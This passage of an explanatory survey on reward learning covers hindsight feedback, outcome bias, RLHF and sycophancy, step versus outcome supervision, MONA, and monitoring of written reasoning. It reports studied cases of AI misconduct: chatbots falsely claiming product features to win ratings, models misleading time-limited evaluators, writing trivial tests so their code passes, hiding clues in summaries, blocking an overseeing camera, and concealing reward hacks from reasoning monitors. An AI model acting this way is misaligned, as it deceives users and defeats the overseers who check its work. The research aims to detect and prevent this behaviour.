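U(s) is the total reward the user can expect if the world is in state s, and b(s | z) is the probability the rater gives to s, where z is the rater's state of mind after the conversation. The AI system's answer affects z and therefore b, so an answer can raise its own rating by making the rater too optimistic. This can happen even if the rater has clear preferences and reasons perfectly. The rater's forecast plays the same role as V in a bootstrapped return, except that the system being rated can raise the forecast.

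In the main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needs scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

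Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot admits this, the customer leaves, and the score is 0. Another chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it expecting a score of 1 but gets −1. Under the logistic rule, a customer who compares the two conversations before the television arrives prefers the false one about 73 per cent of the time, while one who compares them afterwards prefers the honest one equally often. A reward model trained on the early comparisons would learn to favour the false claim. Liang and colleagues show a similar conversation in which a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two sets had 8K resolution when neither did.

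### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes because real ones take time to arrive, and it may be unethical to let people act on bad advice to see what happens. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model assesses whether the purchase meets the customer's needs, and the customer takes this into account when choosing between two chatbots. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

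During training, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer in place of human raters and simulated the outcomes. Two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbots and gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each of these three settings had ten categories, and every option had a price and eight other features. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and set aside 1,200 further cases for testing.

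The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model. Both scores range from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
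| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings left the simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. It also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight training (RLHS) improved true utility. The shopping training also affected other tasks. On questions testing whether a model can recognise invented answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after RLHS.

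We can learn about people from these results only if the simulated customer rates as people do. To check this, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. If the true rate of agreement with the majority were only 74 per cent, all ten would still match about one time in twenty.

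### Two hundred people, before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who each went through one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings and ten used a version trained with RLHS. Participants read what they needed, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

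| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate here is how often people regretted their decision, which differs from the regret formula used in reward learning. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

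The study shows that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality, although the task made that difference easy to hide. Participants couldn't check the chatbot's claims and weren't spending their own money. Before the second rating, buyers learned the fact that most affects the true-utility score, whereas people may discover the faults in a real purchase slowly or not at all. Participants were also rating advice they had just acted on, while paid raters often have no decision to make.

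Luck also had little effect on the outcome, because the chatbot already had the product details. A bad purchase therefore usually meant bad advice, which made hindsight an unusually reliable guide to the quality of the advice.

### Why an imperfect simulator can help

A simulator will sometimes be wrong, but its mistakes do less harm if the rated answer can't cause them. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that the chatbot's claims don't affect how it simulates the product.

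In the earlier example of the shop with no 8K television, suppose the simulator is wrong about 20 per cent of purchases, whatever the chatbot said. A customer who believes the false claim and buys a set then appears to score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. The honest chatbot's customer buys nothing and scores 0, so honesty still gets the higher score.

Now suppose the simulator processes the conversation and treats the false claim as true with probability q. The purchase appears to score q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1, which is above 0 whenever q is more than one half. If q is 0.2, the score is −0.6, as before. But unlike the fixed error rate of 20 per cent, q depends on what the chatbot says. This simulator therefore has the same weakness as a rater who believes the chatbot, because training can raise q by making the chatbot's lies more convincing.

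The simulator doesn't have to be a stronger model than the chatbot. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own PPO training, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

A simulator that doesn't read the conversation can still give misleading ratings. If the simulator in the example were wrong more than half the time, it would favour the false claim. A chatbot might also learn which products the simulator overrates. If the simulator treats every expensive television as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can earn good ratings by recommending expensive ones. This second problem is an inference from the method, and the experiments didn't test for it.

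The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps of the future misjudges the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. A catch-all error handler that corrupts records after a year could still get a good rating from someone who had seen a simulated week.

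### Outcome bias

When luck affects the outcome, hindsight can make ratings worse. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge others' decisions after learning the outcomes. In one case, a doctor decides that a man with heart pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The doctor's decision and the information behind it were the same in both versions of the case, but on a scale from −3 to 3, twenty students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

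Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory, as many of the original students had done. Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Neither study included people who didn't learn the outcome, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

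People who think outcomes shouldn't count can still show the bias. Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the students afterwards, and seven said outcomes shouldn't count, yet those seven had given better ratings to successes. The 44 people in the replication who held this view did the same, with average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Most people in the replication thought outcomes should count, so many raters may not regard the bias as a mistake.

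Outcome bias can even make a worse decision-maker look better. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck, lost, switched to the half-red deck and lost again. In another, the classmate won with the unknown deck, switched anyway and won again.

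The switch makes more sense after the loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards. Yet after the two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey think an outcome is useful evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive the judge. Suppose half of an AI system's code changes are careless, and 40 per cent of the careless changes fail, compared with 10 per cent of the careful ones. A reviewer who can't tell them apart should conclude that a failed change has a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 per cent chance of being careless. If the reviewer already knows that a change was careful, its failure is no reason to mark it down.

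People may judge by outcomes even when they give ratings before the outcome is known. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest this comes from a prospective form of outcome bias. If raters have this bias, they might undervalue a change that makes an unreliable program somewhat less likely to fail, because they still expect it to fail.

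### When hindsight corrects a rating and when it corrupts one

Baron and Hershey also described a man who could have $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. The gamble pays $240 on average, which is more than the certain $200. Forty people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. Their average rating for choosing the gamble was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 more highly if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

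The effect on a reward model depends on the odds and what the rater believed about them. The table applies the logistic rule to this gamble and two variations, counting each $100 as one point. Before the outcome, the rater compares the average payments they expect, and afterwards they compare the $200 with what the gamble actually paid.

| The gamble | What the rater believes beforehand | True average | Chooses the gamble before the outcome | Chooses the gamble after the outcome |
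|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | the true odds | $240 | 60% | 61% |
| 30% chance of $300 | an 80% chance of $300 | $90 | 60% | 30% |
| 95% chance of $300, 5% chance of losing $2,500 | the true odds | $160 | 40% | 69% |

Hindsight distorts individual ratings of the original gamble. A rater who sees the gamble lose prefers the $200 about 88 per cent of the time, although the gamble was a sound choice. Over many ratings, however, the wins and losses roughly balance, so a reward model would learn almost the same preference from ratings given before or after the outcome is known.

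If an adviser has exaggerated the odds of a gamble, seeing the outcome corrects the ratings. Raters who believed the adviser prefer the gamble to the $200, even though it is much worse, but most of them see it lose and change their minds. As in the television example, the raters learn something from the outcome that the adviser may have known already.

When one option carries a rare, large loss, ratings given after the outcome is known make the reward model wrongly prefer that option, even with unlimited data. Each comparison records which option did better but not by how much, so 19 small wins outweigh one disaster. A catch-all handler would have the same advantage if its hidden failures were rare but very costly. Ratings from 1 to 5 wouldn't solve this, because even a disaster can't score below 1. These figures follow from the choice rule, and it would take an experiment to show whether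 real raters behave this way.

People can learn which strategy works from a series of outcomes, as they did in the experiments on moral dilemmas, but a single result from a gamble with known odds tells them nothing about whether the decision was good. Reminding raters of the reasons behind a decision may reduce the bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions had this effect.

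### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

People who rate language models often have to judge answers quickly and without seeing their results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people with limited time could spot a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained on a reward meant to imitate human judgement.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. A language model had chosen one and generated an argument for it. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They were rating work they hadn't produced, so the results apply to raters more directly than most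 of the psychology research does.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they used an automatic reward for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table shows the increase in how often evaluators approved the model's output and how often they approved wrong output.

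| Task and reward | Increase in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong arguments had become more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

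Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model was not given the passage. The model under training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to produce answers that sounded correct.

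Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the language model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and they suggest that a strict limit on length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

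The original study therefore gives a poor estimate of how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It still shows that people can become worse at spotting errors when the reward favours plausible answers and includes no means of checking the facts. It doesn't show how much the time limits contributed, because every group had one.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they have read it. In 2025, OpenAI began using these ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

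OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably contributed, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

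OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive. The trial had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up data, since both relied heavily on how people reacted to the model at the time. A user encouraged to quit a job may like the answer for weeks before regretting it.

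The evidence that immediate ratings caused the harm is weaker in the OpenAI case than in the shopping experiment, because OpenAI didn't report results from removing only the thumbs-up signal. Some users may also enjoy agreement for its own sake. Their thumbs-up would then accurately reflect what they liked and involve no forecast.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference for agreement among raters can grow during training. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief gets one score and every answer that corrects it gets another. Their formula then reduces to

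odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × gap)

where the gap is how much higher agreement scores, and β is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model agrees 30 per cent of the time at first and the gap is 0.5. With β = 2, it ends up agreeing about 54 per cent of the time, and with β = 4, about 76 per cent. A model that agrees only 1 per cent of the time at first reaches less than 3 per cent with β = 2, so the same biased ratings do far less damage to a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs.

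In their experiments, gaps in the reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. Their theory assumes that raters are biased but not why, so it applies whether raters misjudge the consequences of agreement, have a cached liking for it or enjoy it.

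### Poor foresight or a cached value

A mistaken immediate rating may come from either poor foresight or a cached value. The customer who bought the wrong television may have thought ahead carefully but relied on a false fact from the chatbot. Or they may have given a good rating because friendly, confident service had usually worked out well in the past.

The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in the shopping study doesn't show which of these happened. People clearly used the new information in their second rating, but we can't tell from this how they arrived at the first.

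The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study provide clearer evidence of poor foresight. They ran the programs to see what would happen, which is unlike consulting a cached value, but still approved incorrect ones because they tried too few cases. The readers' judgments are harder to interpret. One reader agreed with an argument because of its statistics, which the model had invented. That could reflect a cached trust in numbers, or an ordinary inference from evidence the reader had no time to check.

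Hindsight feedback also lets raters learn from outcomes they usually don't see. Over time, this could improve their cached values and make their later immediate ratings more accurate. But if the outcomes come from a simulator, raters could also learn its mistakes and repeat them in ratings they give without it. Each participant in the shopping study made only one purchase, so the study couldn't detect either effect.

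## Training experiments that reward steps or final results

Most experiments comparing process-based and outcome-based supervision have used mathematics problems, because software can check the final answer and a reader can check the working line by line. Hired annotators judged the steps in the earliest experiments. Later experiments have used AI judges, repeated attempts to finish the solution from a given step, and proof-checking software.

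### School problems: similar answers, sounder working

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model on school word problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right final answer, how often human annotators found a wrong step. Checking only the final answer misses the second kind of error. In one such solution, the model worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and still arrived at the correct total of 12 for two days.

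In the most outcome-based method, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem and was trained on those that ended in the right number. In the most process-based one, it was trained to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. They trained one reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right. They trained another on the annotators' labels for 1,560 solutions to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

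| Training examples | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on results | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on results | 14.8% | 4.4% |
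| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The training examples had little effect on the final answers but a large effect on the reasoning. Outcome-based supervision therefore required less labeling to get similar final answers, since it needs only a number for each problem instead of a full solution.

The human step labels added little. The last two rows differ by less than one percentage point, and the estimates of flawed reasoning are noisy. The 4.4 per cent estimate, for example, would fall to 0.6 per cent if both annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, and rise to 8.3 per cent if one annotator was enough. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from imitating human solutions and from using a reward model of either kind.

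One reason may be that the reward model trained on results had learned to assess steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched only 77 per cent of the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps can help produce a highly rated result. For instance, a system may raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

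The annotators also had more trouble judging solutions that reached the right final answer, which matter most here. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualification test and joined the project. On the training problems, they agreed 92 per cent of the time about which step went wrong first. When the final answer was right and they had to say whether the reasoning was flawed, they agreed 87 per cent of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.34.

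### Human labels on harder problems

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. They trained reward models and tested how well each could pick a correct solution from many candidates. They didn't use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions.

The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 candidate solutions to each. It did better than both majority voting and a reward model trained on final results, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 per cent for the reward model trained on final results and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

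The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to check, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Labellers therefore had to consider where a step led as well as whether it was right. They knew the correct final answer, but the researchers withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one approach.

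Early in the project, labellers chose between possible next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if there was no positive one. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. For about 95 per cent of the data, the researchers instead gave labellers complete solutions and had them stop at the first negative step.

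Labellers could also mark unclear steps as neutral, such as subtly misleading ones or poor but technically valid suggestions. This let the researchers decide later how to treat them. They counted neutral steps as positive and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was acceptable. Counting neutral steps as negative, or using the lowest probability instead of the product, gave results between 77.4 and 77.8 per cent, so these choices hardly mattered. The product slightly favours short solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step one 0.36.

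This comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The labellers had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly, while the reward model trained on results had about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their best reward model in place of the labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. At every data set size, the models trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-answer checks or on the best reward model's single verdict on each whole solution.

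Step labels probably help because they show where a solution went wrong. If 90 per cent of solutions to a hard problem are wrong, learning that another one is wrong provides only about 0.15 bits of information. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contained the first mistake adds 3.3 bits.

Step labels also had an advantage on easy problems. On the easiest fifth, the reward model trained on results did slightly worse when choosing from more candidates, because it scored some of the extra wrong solutions too highly. The one trained on step labels did not have this problem. Lightman and colleagues think the difference was smaller in Uesato and colleagues' study because it used fewer step labels. In their own data, a small number of step labels was about as useful as a large number of outcome labels.

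### A correct step and a promising step

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers have estimated them from results. They have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this measures how likely the model is to succeed from that step, not whether the step is correct. A correct step scores low if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model, and a wrong step scores high if the model often recovers from it.

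A step's promise is a value in the reinforcement-learning sense because it depends on what happens next and on who finishes the solution, whereas its correctness depends only on the step and what came before it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a common version of this method, in which a step counts as correct if at least one of eight attempts to finish the solution succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, then

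P(step counts as correct) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

If the model recovers from a wrong step in 10 per cent of attempts, the step has a 57 per cent chance of counting as correct. If it finishes a hard problem from a correct step in only 5 per cent of attempts, that step has a 66 per cent chance of counting as wrong.

They compared reward models trained on labels from this method, from an AI judge and from the human annotators hired by Lightman and colleagues. One test was to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there wasn't one. The scores below, out of 100, combine accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The last column shows how often each reward model chose a solution with the right final answer from eight candidates.

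| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding errors: school problems | Finding errors: olympiad problems | Finding errors: average of four sets | Right final answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to finish | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best overall for finding errors, despite fewer samples. Labels based on promise did well on school problems but badly on olympiad problems, where the reward model trained on them accepted only 41 per cent of the flawless solutions, compared with 87 per cent for the one trained on human labels. We would expect this if sound steps in hard problems looked bad because the model couldn't finish the solution from them.

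The order reverses in the last column, although the differences are small and a majority vote scored higher than all three, at 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test gives credit for choosing a solution with flawed reasoning and a right answer, so it inflates the scores of reward models that don't penalize such solutions. They also found that existing step-based reward models often gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that these models had partly gone back to scoring the answer.

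Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only the solutions where the AI judge and the attempts to finish agreed on where the error was, which left about 40 per cent of the data. A reward model trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the AI judge's labels.

The AI judge in this comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, was much weaker than current models, so the results probably understate how well an AI judge can now label steps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), the later model Gemini 3 Pro labelled each step after seeing the correct final answer, and a smaller model learned to predict its labels. Knowing the answer can help a judge spot mistakes, but it might also make the judge too lenient towards a weak step in a solution that reaches the correct answer, much as outcomes influence people's ratings of decisions.

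### Checked answers and step rewards without annotators

When software can check a final answer, developers often use that check as the reward, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that adding a learned judge of steps brings back two problems that the check had removed: the judge is hard to inspect, and an AI system can learn to exploit its mistakes. The paper instead proposes programmed checks on each step, based on the types of input and output it should have. Such a check could confirm that a step returned a date when the next step needs one, but not necessarily that the date was right.

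Mathematical proofs often have no final number to compare with a correct answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label proof steps, then trains a reward model on these labels to evaluate proofs written in ordinary language. The labels cost less than those from human experts and don't depend on another AI model's output.

Neither approach extends easily to an AI agent that has to search for information or change files, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers then estimate an action's quality from eventual outcomes. In that case, the reward for each step measures how likely the step is to lead to a good outcome, even though developers may call it process supervision.

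Theory gives some support for rewarding only final results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the extra data needed to learn from outcomes rather than step rewards is at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This holds only if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, for example, a twenty-step task could still need 400 times as many examples.

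Rewarding steps, however, makes each case more expensive to label. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that reaches a regulatory verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning, so each case needs 12 step labels but only one outcome label. Labeling steps could still cost less overall if training on outcomes alone required hundreds of times as many cases.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* suggests that any advantage of step rewards in experiments probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. But its theorem is about how much data a learner needs, and a final-answer check can still miss flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

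The paper also proves that, where a developer can check answers or have a model finish solutions, an advantage function can serve as an optimal step reward. If V is the chance of reaching the right answer, the reward for a step is the change in that chance:

step reward = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Suppose a solution starts with a 0.5 chance of success, which rises to 0.8, falls to 0.6 and reaches 1 with the right answer. The step rewards are the changes in that chance, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4, totaling 0.5. The intermediate values cancel, as in the earlier sum of advantages around a loop, so an AI system can't raise its total by spending extra time on promising steps.

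### MONA: optimising one step at a time

Step rewards don't necessarily stop an AI system from planning a way to exploit its reward. If training adds up the rewards, the system can learn to take an action that earns little now but makes undeserved reward easier to earn later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a method that removes this incentive.

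In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action aₜ that maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor. MONA instead trains the system to maximise

rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how good the action is, including its likely consequences. Later rewards do not affect the training of earlier actions. The system can still act in ways that bring later benefits, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

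In one of the environments, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a reward if the program passes. The table uses invented figures to show what the model learns about choosing tests under each method.

| Choice of tests | Overseer's approval | Expected reward for passing later | Ordinary training, with approval added | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
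| Trivial | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests even when the overseer's approval counts towards the total reward, because the later reward for passing the tests outweighs that approval. MONA favours thorough tests because it uses the reward for passing to train the model to write the program, but not to train it to write the tests.

In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Its programs passed more of its own tests without getting better at the real task. The model trained with MONA wrote better programs, though they passed fewer of its own tests.

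In the second environment, the model summarised each loan application and then made a decision based on the summary. The reward favoured decisions biased by the applicant's nationality, which the summary should not have revealed. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues to the nationality in the summary so that it could use them later, while MONA prevented this.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera would stop the agent after the first box, but the agent earned more reward if it delivered others. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and keep delivering boxes. With MONA, it delivered only one.

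These experiments used software and AI models to provide the approval, so they test the training method and not how well people would do as overseers. The tasks were also short or simple enough for the researchers to know in advance what the exploit would be.

Uesato and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2022. They pointed out that a system trained to maximise users' total satisfaction has an incentive to change what users want, whereas a system rewarded for each action separately does not, because later changes in users' preferences don't affect the reward for earlier actions. One of their methods already treated each step of a solution as a separate task. The model wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and continued from there.

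MONA has limits that follow from its formula. It can't prevent a one-step exploit, such as an action that immediately deceives the overseer. It will also miss a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of the plan's early steps. And if the overseer waits to see the results before approving an action, this again creates an incentive to tamper with them.

MONA also reduces the harm from confusing value with reward. Approval that takes the future into account is much like a value, but a system trained with MONA doesn't add it up over many steps. Training therefore gives it no incentive to stay in a promising position, unlike the agent in the three-state example.

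### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge scoring steps could read that reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn reward without properly doing the task.

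During training, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 went unmentioned in the reasoning, compared with about 46 of the 126, so the number mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Someone who looked for shortcuts only by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving when its behaviour was getting worse.

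Google also looked at a comparable training run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

To hide shortcuts in this way, a model needs some control over what it writes while reasoning. Cheng points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026. This shows that models can have a lot of control over their written reasoning, but not that accidental penalties gave Gemini 3.1 Pro this ability.

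Correcting a wrong step in the mathematics experiments improved the work under review, because the written steps were that work. Google's penalty applied to reasoning that served as evidence about the work, and made that evidence less reliable. Uesato and colleagues had warned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent how a model reaches its answer. Google now cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still penalise a shortcut they detect in the solution itself.

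## What each way of judging implies for supervising AI systems

Experiments on supervision have mostly varied whether a step or a final result earns the reward, and have seldom varied how the judge arrives at a score. A rater can judge either a step or a result by using foresight or a cached value, which gives four cases. Suppose that people rate a coding agent, an AI system that edits a program over many steps. A step is a single edit, such as adding a catch-all error handler. The result is the finished program, together with its test results and the agent's report. Even a rater who judges results has to use foresight or a cached value, because most of the consequences of a finished program are still to come.

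### Cached values applied to steps

In the worked example, raters with cached values of +0.6 for the catch-all handler and −0.2 for stopping with an error chose the handler 69 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent proposes a third change, which makes the program put any record it can't process into a separate file and carry on with the rest. The true value of this change is +0.3, but the raters have never seen it done, so their cached value is 0. They would choose the handler over the new change about 65 per cent of the time, while raters who look ahead would choose the new change about 76 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on the cached judgements would score familiar edits, including harmful ones, above sound unfamiliar ones.

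Some evidence suggests that raters favour familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites research that attributes the sameness of AI writing partly to this bias in human preference data. But raters may like familiar text because it is easy to read, so the role of cached values is an inference.

The assumption that raters like defensive code may also be wrong. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) compared developers' ratings of coding agents' work with and without unnecessary defensive measures. With them, average satisfaction was 2.58 out of 5, and developers would have accepted the work unchanged in 38 per cent of cases. Without them, the figures were 3.85 and 78 per cent. These developers didn't reward caution automatically, although unnecessary work may be easier to spot than a hidden failure.

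### Foresight applied to steps

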